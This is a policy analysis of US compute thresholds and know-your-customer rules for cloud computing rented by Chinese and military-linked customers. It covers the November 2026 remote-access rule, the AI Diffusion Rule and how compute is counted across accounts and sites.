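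Not every request for "simulation" is for this kind of work. One PLA buyer wanted a server with Nvidia H20s for a simulated "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest that such a server could help with modelling weapons, but the buyer probably had another use in mind. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, manages only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and almost any other data-centre chip would be better for serious 64-bit simulation.

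### Frontier compute as a measure of military risk

A high training threshold serves the military aim only if the models that take the most compute to train are also the most dangerous in military hands. Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, call this assumption a mirage. They argue that officials wanted something they could measure, chose compute, and gradually came to treat it as the danger itself.

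Some military AI models are small enough to run on battlefield hardware. Ukraine uses models with a few million parameters on Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers that Gupta and Reddie rate at about a fourteenth of the power of one H200. Russia has used smuggled Jetson modules for autonomous targeting, according to the US Army War College article *Constraint Breeds Lethality*. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences have run a target-recognition model on battlefield hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. These systems have to work when communications fail, so engineers have a reason to keep them small however much computing they can rent.

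McFaul and Bresnick argue, on the other side, that if export controls slow China's commercial developers, the PLA will get worse models later. The PLA takes its language models from these developers, and China's most capable models come from them, not the government. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* similarly argues that the chips behind advanced language models serve China's military directly and indirectly. The transfer to the military may be quite direct in Zhipu's case. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news summary of the House committees' report, says that people linked to a Chinese military cyber-intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times. What they discussed is unknown.

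This argument can also apply to small models, because some of them get their abilities from large models that took a great deal of compute to train. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that researchers linked to the PLA often distil American models into small systems they can run locally. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analysed over 60 of the papers, said the researchers were trying to copy the reasoning steps of Western models as well as their answers.

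Open-weight models also have to be trained before an army can download them. If the strongest ones come from Chinese companies, limiting those companies' compute could delay everyone's access to them, including the PLA's.

That is a good answer for a government deciding how many chips China should have, but it is less helpful for a cloud company deciding which customers to check. The military user and the company that trained the model are usually different customers. Checking the developer may reveal a dangerous model under development, but it won't reveal a PLA laboratory that downloads the model six months later. A lack of American computing doesn't reliably stop the developer either. Zhipu produced its cyber model while on the Entity List, and McFaul and Bresnick cite reports that it trains on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

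Training compute is a reasonable guide to where a new general capability will first appear. It is little help in predicting who will use that capability in a war, and almost no help with sonar, drones or facial recognition. A high threshold can therefore be defended on military grounds only as an early warning about general-purpose models.

Gupta and Reddie propose replacing compute thresholds with tests of what an AI system can do. They would treat a system as weaponised if someone intends it to cause serious harm or if it could do so immediately, whatever its developer wanted. A crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find military targets would not count as weaponised. This test captures the danger better than a count of operations does, but like other capability tests, it would come too late for a customer check.

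They also complain that compute thresholds are too easy to renegotiate when governments haven't defined the harm they want to prevent. Their example is the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. This is a good reason to write down which military uses a threshold is meant to address, but it only weakly supports switching to capability tests, since a government under pressure from industry could relax the tests too.

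### Where a workable range exists

For rented computing, the Stanford study's bounds test is whether a military use needs more computing than the military could get without an American provider.

For the smaller jobs, the answer is clearly no. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked to buy sixteen H100s for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using DeepSeek and Qwen models. Running for a year at 40 percent utilisation, those chips would perform about 2×10^23 operations, twenty times what the example institute needs and thousands of times what ChatBIT took. Export controls cover the H100, but the laboratory could have got the same total by using more, slower chips.

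Simulation gives a similar result, at least for a national weapons programme. China is widely reported to have built supercomputers that can perform 10^18 or more 64-bit operations per second. Even at 5 percent utilisation, such a machine would finish the thousand hypersonic simulations in just over a day. An institute with lower priority might wait months for access, which could explain why a PLA unit looked for computing elsewhere.

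Inference has no minimum scale. A thousand copies of a model can run on one cluster or on dozens of unrelated accounts, because they don't need to exchange data quickly. The Stanford team had the same difficulty with codebreaking. A limit on rented computing could reduce the number of attacks a cyber unit runs at once, but the unit could still run some below any limit.

The remaining military use is training general-purpose models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A cluster of that size could perform about 2.6×10^25 operations in a full year at 40 percent utilisation, so at least one Chinese company already had that much compute available in 2024. If the PLA gains a real advantage only from models as good as the efficient developer's, which took 6×10^25 operations to train, a threshold could be set between those two figures.

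The upper bound of the range would be only 2.3 times the lower, and the range may no longer exist. Other Chinese companies probably have larger clusters than DeepSeek had in 2024. And if a model like DeepSeek-V3 is useful enough to a military, as the PLA's requests suggest, the upper bound drops to about 3×10^24, which leaves no range.

| Military use | Operations needed | Available without an American provider | Workable range? |
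|---|---|---|---|
| Training a general-purpose model | 3×10^24 to 10^26 | At least 2.6×10^25 a year for one company | Perhaps, from 2.6×10^25 to 6×10^25 |
| Adapting an open-weight model | 10^19 to 10^22 | About 2×10^23 a year from sixteen H100s or equivalent | No |
| Training a narrow model | 10^18 to 10^21 | The same | No |
| Running a model at scale for a year | 10^23 to 10^24, or more | Divisible among many small clusters | No |
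| Physics simulation | 10^18 to 10^22 | Domestic supercomputers | No |

The table probably understates the value of renting because it treats China's chips as available for military work, when companies and laboratories have to compete for them. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 documents, describes distillation as one way Chinese organisations compensate for limited access to chips. When computing is scarce, even a modest rental frees a domestic chip for other work. But this benefit depends on the total China rents, which a threshold for individual customers doesn't limit.

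### The case for two triggers

For four of the five uses, you can't tell a military job from a civilian one by the amount of computing. A model that finds destroyers in satellite images takes no more operations than one that finds swimming pools. The difference is the customer, so the rule for these uses should depend on who that is.

A high threshold, set to catch frontier models, could apply to everyone. But customers with military links would go through the full checks at a much lower threshold, or as soon as they opened an account.

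Any low threshold is hard to defend. A trigger of 10^22 operations would just catch the example institute but miss ChatBIT, which used about 1/400 of that. To catch the ship detector, the trigger would have to drop to about 10^18, or about 40 minutes of work for one H100. At that level the provider gains nothing by counting, so an organisation on the Entity List should have no allowance. A small allowance makes more sense where the customer's link to the military is weak. For example, a university with a defence laboratory could have 10^20 operations per student account, worth about $350 at late 2023 prices, before anyone asked further questions.

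US export rules already use a trigger of this kind, based on the purpose of the work, however small the job. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies that they might need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider if they knew, or had reason to know, that it would train AI models for customers from China or other arms-embargoed countries, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, adds that the requirement can apply even when nothing involved is on the government's list of controlled items.

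The bounds test suggests that refusing to rent to the institute achieves little if it can adapt its model on chips at home. I think this is mostly right, and supporters of a low trigger should not promise that it will deny a military anything important. It would still make some work slower or more expensive. It would also produce information, since Egan and Heim wanted their scheme to reveal substantial attempts by PLA-linked organisations to get American computing. A report that a known weapons institute has tried to rent sixteen chips may be worth more to an intelligence agency than the chips are to the institute. These benefits are modest, but a low trigger could be cheap enough for them to justify it.

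### Hidden links, false suspicion and small providers

A provider can't apply a lower threshold to military customers until it knows which customers are military, so it has to check something about every customer. For most accounts, it could automatically compare the customer's name, country and payment details with government lists. It would need to trace owners by hand only after a match or some other warning sign.

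However, ownership is a poor guide to military links in China. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* studied 338 organisations that had won AI-related contracts from the PLA. Close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts, more than any other group. A beneficial-ownership check on such a company could be accurate and still miss its link to the military, which comes from a contract rather than ownership.

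A government could use procurement records to give providers a list of known PLA contractors. But the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer available online, so the list would become harder to update. A customer could also set up a new company to avoid the list. Egan and Heim note that the US Treasury's financial-crime agency has struggled with shell companies despite decades of customer checks at banks, so cloud companies should not expect to do much better.

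Broader warning signs would catch more of these customers, along with many innocent ones. ChatBIT's researchers included people from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University, but a rule that treated everyone with ties to those universities as military would mostly affect people who have never worked on a weapon. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 100,000 customers have military links, and that its screening finds 9 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 innocent customers. If each of them lost access until an investigation ended, the low trigger would no longer be a small burden on customers. A customer flagged on weak evidence should be able to keep working up to a small limit while the provider asks questions, and should be able to appeal.

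Providers have reasons to be stricter than that. *Rescind and Replace* (2025), an analysis of the May 2025 guidance by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the government may put a foreign company on the Entity List for supporting the training of military models even if the company broke no rule. A provider could therefore be punished even if it didn't know what its customer was doing. A cautious provider might refuse anyone with a Chinese surname or address, which would be unfair and would push customers towards providers that report nothing.

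The burden would fall most heavily on small providers. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to involve only a few companies, mostly large ones such as Microsoft and Google, because few others could supply enough chips to pass the threshold. A low threshold would also cover small providers, since a single server is enough to fine-tune a model or train a ship detector. When the government asked for comments on its 2022 chip controls, one respondent warned that smaller companies would either break complicated rules without knowing it or refuse legitimate business to be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, but simplified some of them. A free government screening service would help more, because a small provider could submit a name and get an answer without employing a specialist in Chinese corporate records.

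### The institute under two triggers

The military-linked institute could adapt its open-weight model in about eighteen days on sixteen H100s. With two triggers, one based on compute and one on identity, the general threshold for training runs could stay at 3×10^25, which sorts the other three example customers correctly. The institute's identity would determine whether the provider checked it.

| How the institute gets its computing | Single threshold of 3×10^25 | Two triggers |
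|---|---|---|
| Rents under its own name and is on the Entity List | **Miss** | Checked |
| Rents through a subsidiary that it openly owns | **Miss** | Checked, if the provider traces the owner |
| Pays a private contractor to rent for it | **Miss** | **Miss**, unless the provider knows of the contract |
| Uses an AI company's model to prepare its data, then trains at home | **Miss** | **Miss** |
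| Does everything on its own chips | Not a customer | Not a customer |

The private contractor is the most realistic of these for an institute that wants to hide. The PLA unit that wanted V100s or A100s in 2024 took a similar route by asking a supplier to provide them. To catch such a customer, the provider would have to ask the contractor who the work was for and be able to check the answer. Egan and Heim would have providers ask customers about anyone they sublet to, but only when those customers approach the high threshold. Asking small accounts the same question would be the most useful addition to a low trigger, though also the easiest for a dishonest contractor to evade.

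## US limits on computing rented by foreign customers, 2024 to 2026

The US government has not adopted Egan and Heim's scheme, but between January 2024 and November 2026 it tried several other ways to control who could use American AI chips. The table compares them. D:5 countries are those under a US arms embargo, including China.

| Measure | Who it covers | Trigger | Consequence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
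| Customer-identification proposal (January 2024) | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Any account; for a report, training a "large AI model" | Identity check; report to the government | Not final when Biden left office |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Chip buyers in most countries | More than 26.9 million TPP a year | Export licence | Never enforced |
| End-use guidance (May 2025) | Customers from D:5 countries | Work on military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction | Possible licence | Issued as guidance |
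| Rule on H200-class chips (January 2026) | Buyers in China and Macau, and their remote users | Any shipment | Licence with conditions | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Companies with headquarters or a parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Access to more than 12 million TPP | Licence for the data centre or its supplier | In force; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |

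### Identity checks for every foreign customer

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing the customer rented. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment and contact details, IP addresses and the names of any beneficial owners. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same.

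The amount of computing mattered only for a second duty. A provider would have had to report a foreign customer to the Commerce Department if the provider knew that the customer's order could be used to train a "large AI model" with capabilities that might help in a cyberattack. BIS did not set the size of such a model, but planned to publish technical conditions separately and change them as needed. Until then, the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order was the default.

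BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked BIS for a threshold of 10^26 operations. Cloud providers needed a specific figure to set up warnings. But no publicly known model had crossed that threshold by then, so providers would at first have had almost no customers to report.

The identity check, similar to the light one Egan and Heim considered for every account, would have been more useful. But an American company with American owners would still have passed, even if it was renting on behalf of a Chinese laboratory.

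BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks could in principle have gone ahead because they rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. There was apparently still no identity-check requirement in mid-2026, when the semiconductor newsletter Chip Briefing's *Weekly* reported that Michelle Nie of the research institute CNAS was calling for a way to close the remote-access gap. The recommendations included a know-your-customer requirement for cloud providers.

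### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. A buyer in most other countries could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Those chips would perform 2.1×10^25 operations in a year at 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers. Because the allowance would have renewed each year and the buyer would have kept the chips, a company could have built up a much larger cluster over several years.

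The allowance applied to owning chips, while for rentals BIS relied on controlling the trained model. Companies would have needed a licence to export the parameters of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS therefore told cloud providers that if a customer based abroad was training a model that large on rented chips, they should suspect that the customer would take the parameters home. This addressed a weakness in Egan and Heim's case for cloud rental, since closing a customer's account does not recover a model the customer has already downloaded.

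The limit for models could also rise. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI rules, calls it an "adjustable compute-based threshold". BIS tied the limit to open-weight models because it saw little point in controlling a closed model less powerful than one anyone could download. The Stanford team had used the same reasoning for its lower bound on supercomputers. Training compute was a rough measure of a model's power, though, since an efficient closed model could be more capable than an open one trained with more compute.

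China's commerce ministry condemned the rule and promised to protect Chinese interests. American industry and US allies also protested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026), BIS planned to formally rescind the rule by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. BIS formally rescinded it that November.

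### Purpose and product limits

Instead of a worldwide limit, BIS issued guidance in May 2025 on military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. The guidance applies to computing jobs of any size, but it did not give providers a standard way to check what their customers are doing.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed the rules on physical exports to China and Macau. It began reviewing licence applications for chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

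BIS names AMD's MI325X as another chip that qualifies. Based on AMD's published speed, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, and its bandwidth is 6,000. The limits are so close to these figures that BIS seems to have set them to fit existing products. That is a sensible way to define which chips may be sold, but it doesn't show how much computing a customer could safely have.

The conditions attached to a licence do deal with customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, a law firm's summary, lists several:

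- The buyer may not transfer the parameters of a model trained on the chips to anyone whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- Prohibited users may not have direct or indirect remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.
- The applicant must give BIS a list of remote end users.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the United States.

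The condition on remote access covers people who only use a finished model, a group that Egan and Heim's proposal left out. It is also the hardest condition to enforce, because the laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the exporter claims, but after delivery BIS relies largely on the buyer to report who is using it. American officials had the same problem with supercomputers in the 1990s.

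### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS had held since January 2009 that renting out computing was not an export, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this position. BIS still controls the chip, but whether a data centre may receive it now depends on whom the data centre will serve. Another law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sets out the main test. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

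A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because coverage depends on where the parent company has its headquarters. The Shanghai office of a German carmaker is not covered, for the same reason. The headquarters test is easier to apply than a test of military links, but most of the companies it covers have no such links.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the government can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Never asking a data centre about its customers therefore does not protect a supplier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. In practice, this is a know-your-customer duty, though BIS enforces it through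 chip licences and leaves companies to work out most of the procedure.

The rule continues to apply after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Brazil buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. Under export law, a change of use inside a foreign country can count as a transfer, so the operator would need a licence even though the chips had not moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an operator who took no part in the original export. Operators also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

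Data centres that already served covered companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Losing access to American suppliers would be a serious penalty for an operator that needs new chips every year or two. Morrison Foerster also reports that BIS made "contestable" claims about whether similar earlier arrangements had been legal, so some operators may worry about past rentals too.

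BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not the kind of blanket ban that Egan and Heim opposed. But it requires providers to get permission before renting to a large customer, whereas Egan and Heim wanted the government to let most Chinese customers rent while it gathered information.

The rule seems to have a gap inside the United States. The licence requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, none of which occurs when a data centre in Virginia buys chips from Nvidia. BIS says the restrictions target overseas data centres. A Chinese company may therefore still be able to rent a large cluster in the United States, where the government could most easily watch it. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks there.

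### Whose computing counts towards the limit

The 12 million TPP can be in one data centre or spread over several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that work as a single system, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves covered companies from the rest.

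Operators also need to know whether the limit applies to each covered company or to all of them together. BIS's summary refers both to access for "an entity" and to computing supplied to "companies". If a Malaysian data centre rented 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese start-ups, each start-up would have 6.3 million TPP, about half the limit, but together they would have 12.7 million.

If the limit applies to each company, the operator needs to investigate only customers who rent hundreds of chips. If it applies to the combined total, even a small customer could push the data centre over the limit, so the operator would have to check where every customer is headquartered. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a cautious operator will probably assume that the limit applies to the total.

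### What 12 million TPP amounts to

With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation, the calculation for a 90-day run at the limit is:

- 12 million ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5×10^17, operations per second at peak
- 7.5×10^17 × 40% = 3×10^17 operations per second in practice
- 3×10^17 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3×10^24 operations

About 760 H100s would reach this limit, as would about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, since each B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000. Over a full year, a cluster at the limit would perform 9.5×10^24 operations. With 8-bit numbers, both totals would double.

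A customer would need about 510 million TPP, or 32,500 H100s, to complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is 43 times the limit. A customer just under the limit would need more than ten years for the same run.

The next table applies the rule to the example customers and to a model like DeepSeek-V3. It assumes that each customer is Chinese, trains in 90 days and rents from a single overseas data centre with no other covered customers.

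| Training run | Operations | TPP needed | Is a licence required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 2×10^26 | 1.03 billion | Yes |
| Efficient developer | 6×10^25 | 310 million | Yes |
| Retailer's recommendation system | 10^25 | 51 million | No, exempt |
| Model like DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | 17 million | Yes |
| Military-linked institute | 10^22 | 51,000 | No |

### Which danger the number addresses

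BIS says the rule covers computing at a level that "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). This explains why BIS wanted a limit but not why it chose 12 million, since a limit three or four times higher would still have stopped a covered company from training a frontier model in a few months at one site.

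The figure makes more sense as a limit on Chinese companies that are close behind the frontier. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had a TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times what the rule allows. Models like DeepSeek-V3 fall below the compute thresholds in AI laws, but training one at a normal pace would exceed the November limit.

A developer willing to train slowly could stay under the limit on cluster size and train without a licence. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which 758 H100s, just under the limit, could supply in about five months. An additional limit on total operations would prevent this. For example, a limit of 3×10^24 operations in any 12 months would stop a cluster of this size after about four months.

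The limit does little to restrict smaller military jobs. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s for radar and infrared research would have used about 2 percent of the allowance. Adapting an open-weight model with 10^22 operations would take a cluster at the limit about nine hours. The same cluster could run roughly 10,000 copies of DeepSeek-V3, each processing 100 tokens a second, even at 10 percent utilisation. That is plenty for a disinformation campaign or a search for software flaws, two of the uses that worry BIS.

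The May 2025 guidance can still restrict these customers, however little computing they rent. But the new rule applies only to customers with both a covered headquarters and a large amount of rented computing. The two-trigger design for military users would check a customer who met either test. BIS could have come closer to that design by setting no minimum amount of computing for organisations on the Entity List.

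The best security argument for 12 million TPP is therefore McFaul and Bresnick's indirect one, that slowing China's commercial developers would leave the PLA with worse models later. The threshold fits that aim reasonably well, but with it BIS is restricting a large part of China's AI industry to affect a much smaller group of military users. Its licensing decisions will show whether it can distinguish between them.

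### The exemption for recommendation systems

The limit does not apply to companies that rent computing for "commercial recommender systems". BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples and believes their systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

This exemption solves the retailer's problem because BIS can exempt it based on what it uses the computing for, while keeping the compute threshold low enough to cover a model like DeepSeek-V3. Large Chinese shopping and video companies have a strong interest in the exemption because they need computing near their customers in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

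But many of these companies also develop language models. A company could rent 5,000 H100s to recommend videos, then use them to train a chatbot for part of the week. This would probably count as a change of use and require a licence, but the operator would first have to notice the change.

Older recommendation systems are fairly easy to recognise because they spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables of users and products. But developers can build newer ones the way they build language models, and the tests by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp do not show that a provider could tell such a recommender from a chatbot during training.

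Operators could ask for more evidence before accepting the exemption. A real recommendation system needs a steady supply of data on what people watched or bought, and its results go to a shopping site or app. A customer could let an auditor confirm both without showing the data to the cloud company. An operator could also require exempt work to run on a separate cluster, where any other job would stand out. A company renting thousands of chips can afford the cost of these steps.

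### Southeast Asia, Brazil and evasion

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for chips to be diverted. This requirement has no 12 million TPP minimum. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt as long as BIS receives monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

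An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore receive chips without this licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one even if it has no Chinese customers. The exemption puts Asian operators at a disadvantage, but it protects some of the market share that Egan and Heim feared American cloud companies would lose. It also encourages customers to use companies that the US government can supervise more easily.

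BIS can add countries to the list. It also warns governments that they could face import restrictions and tougher treatment under export rules if they tolerate evasion. These threats matter because a single provider can't stop customers from moving to a country without checks. It is unclear whether the United States would carry them out against a trading partner such as Singapore.

### The argument within the US government

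The Commerce Department presents the rule as consistent with its existing policy, reasoning that a Chinese company that needs a licence to buy a chip should not get the same computing by renting the chip in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

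The unusual authorship followed a public dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The week before the rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid upsetting relations with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it." On the day BIS released the rule, Trump left for Asia, expecting to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

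The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on 12 November that the department was already finishing a rule on remote access. Still, companies had no chance to comment on the final text before BIS released the 132-page rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that the "interim final" format let the department skip much of the usual process, as a 2018 export-control law allows.

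The government had good reason to act without notice, because Chinese companies could otherwise have rushed to sign contracts and install chips before the deadline. But this meant that nobody outside the government could test the figure of 12 million beforehand. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how operators should add up linked sites. GAO's criticism of the supercomputer limits suggests that commenters should ask for evidence of how much computing Chinese companies can get elsewhere and an explanation of what the remaining difference would allow those companies to do.

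### Early effects on the market

Suppliers reacted within weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary of its findings (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused related loans. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), SemiAnalysis's own article, describes suppliers and investors as "putting the brakes on anything related to China".

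These effects are much larger than the paperwork costs people usually discuss when considering customer checks. However, the $12.58 billion includes both delays and cancellations, and some of the delayed business may return once operators have licences. The new country licences probably contributed more to the pause in shipments than the 12 million limit did. A plain identity check would probably not have the same effect, because a customer who passed it could start work immediately.

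SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may train their models at home and run them overseas. This would comply with the rule, because inference is much easier to divide among small clusters than training is. But it would move training to China, where the US government can't see it or end a rental. Egan and Heim warned of this loss of control when they opposed a broad ban.

How much moving their computing back to China would slow these companies depends on the chips already there. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is enough power for roughly a million of them. About 3 percent of those, or 30,000, would be enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

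SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this estimate, and the chips are presumably spread among many owners. Even so, if the estimate is correct to within a factor of ten, China has far more computing available inside its borders than one would infer from DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. That would eliminate the narrow range, from 2.6×10^25 to 6×10^25 operations, in which a military threshold on rented training compute might work. The rule could still raise costs for companies with few chips of their own, but it would be unlikely to stop the largest Chinese companies from training a frontier model.

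Patel and colleagues support some restrictions on China but warn that badly designed ones harm American interests. They doubt that politicians have thought through the consequences.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to address the problem more directly by extending export controls to remote access. Lawler argued that controls on physical exports give China "a real tool to sidestep" US restrictions through the cloud. ABC News reports that the House has passed the bill, but it is not yet law. Chip Briefing expected the Senate to pass it, and on 4 December SemiAnalysis still listed it among forthcoming legislation.

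The Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis than a rule that has to treat a change of customer as a transfer of chips. It could also close the apparent gap for data centres inside the United States, where the largest American cloud companies have much of their capacity. BIS would still have to choose a computing threshold, because the Act would not set one. It could extend the 12 million TPP limit to American data centres, or use the new authority to count total operations over a year, which would also catch customers who train slowly on small clusters.

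## Adding up compute across accounts, providers and sites

A threshold of 10^26 operations has no definite meaning until the rule says whose operations to add up, over what period, and whether the total includes other providers and other data centres. Suppose a company with nothing to hide uses 1.2×10^26 operations of rented computing between July and the following April:

| Who rents | Provider | Site | When | Operations |
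|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company | First | Virginia | July to December | 4×10^25 |
| Parent company | First | Oregon | January to April | 3×10^25 |
| Subsidiary | First | Virginia | January to April | 2×10^25 |
| Subsidiary | Second | Texas | January to April | 3×10^25 |

A provider that counts each account at each site separately never counts more than 4×10^25. If the first provider adds up the parent company's two sites, it gets 7×10^25, and adding the subsidiary brings the total to 9×10^25. The total passes 10^26 only when someone adds the compute used at the second provider. Even then, the group avoids a check if the count restarts every January, because it used 4×10^25 in the first year and 8×10^25 in the second.

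### Accounts, companies and owners

Compute is easiest to count by account, but one company can have dozens of accounts, often because each team has its own budget. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for noticing when several accounts belong to one customer. They expect most providers already look for this, to stop people getting around their terms of service. Providers can compare payment cards, tax numbers, IP addresses and device identifiers, though Heim and colleagues warn that a customer can fake much of this information.

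Counting by company still leaves out subsidiaries, so the provider has to trace ownership. The 25 percent ownership test that Egan and Heim borrow from banking works well for identifying who is behind a customer but badly for adding up compute. Suppose an investor holds 30 percent of each of five competing start-ups, and each start-up uses 2.5×10^25 operations. The investor is a beneficial owner of all five, so the test would produce a combined total of 1.25×10^26, even though no single project comes near 10^26. A better rule would add up companies' compute only when the same person or parent company controls them, and keep the 25 percent test for the identity check.

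Hidden control is harder to deal with. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to report their beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. Egan and Heim also suggest that government investigators carry out spot checks, which is realistic at a high threshold because few customers would reach it.

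Resellers can cause unnecessary checks and can also hide clients who should be checked. A reseller that rents 10,000 chips and divides them among 50 clients may cross the threshold even though none of its clients does. A client who rents from several resellers may not appear in any provider's records. The rule could require resellers to count each client's use and report the totals to the original provider.

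### The period and the warnings

A rolling year avoids the January reset. Each day the provider adds up the customer's compute over the previous 365 days, so the group in the example crosses 10^26 in the spring. A company whose ordinary use is close to the threshold could cross it several times a year, but one full check with an annual renewal would be enough.

Under Egan and Heim's procedure, the provider first identifies most large customers from their contracts. It then tracks the chip-hours of the rest, warns them at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and ends their access at 100 percent if they have not completed the checks. The provider should also review any customer whose order grows well beyond the project it described.

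How much notice the 80 percent warning gives depends on the size of the cluster. At 40 percent utilisation, the time left before the customer reaches the threshold is:

| H100s rented | Threshold of 3×10^25 | Threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 88 days | 292 days |
| 20,000 | 9 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | Under 2 days | 6 days |

Tracing the owners of a foreign company could easily take longer than nine days. To allow enough time, a provider could instead start the checks when a customer's current rate of use would take it over the threshold within, say, 60 days. Anyone who rents 20,000 chips would then go through the checks almost immediately.

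Another drawback of ending access at 100 percent is that the customer has by then performed the full number of operations the threshold was meant to flag, and may have a finished model to download. Suspending unchecked customers at 80 percent would be safer.

### Are there customers in the middle?

Egan and Heim expected the warnings to matter for only a few customers, because they thought almost all would use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. Cloud companies don't publish how much each customer uses, so outsiders can't test this directly. Clusters of known size give a rough idea. Not all of those below are rented, but they show the range of sizes that developers find useful.

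| Cluster | Operations in a year at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| Sixteen H100s, requested by a PLA laboratory | 2×10^23 |
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s | 2.6×10^25 |
| Meta's 16,000 H100s for Llama 3 405B | 2×10^26 |
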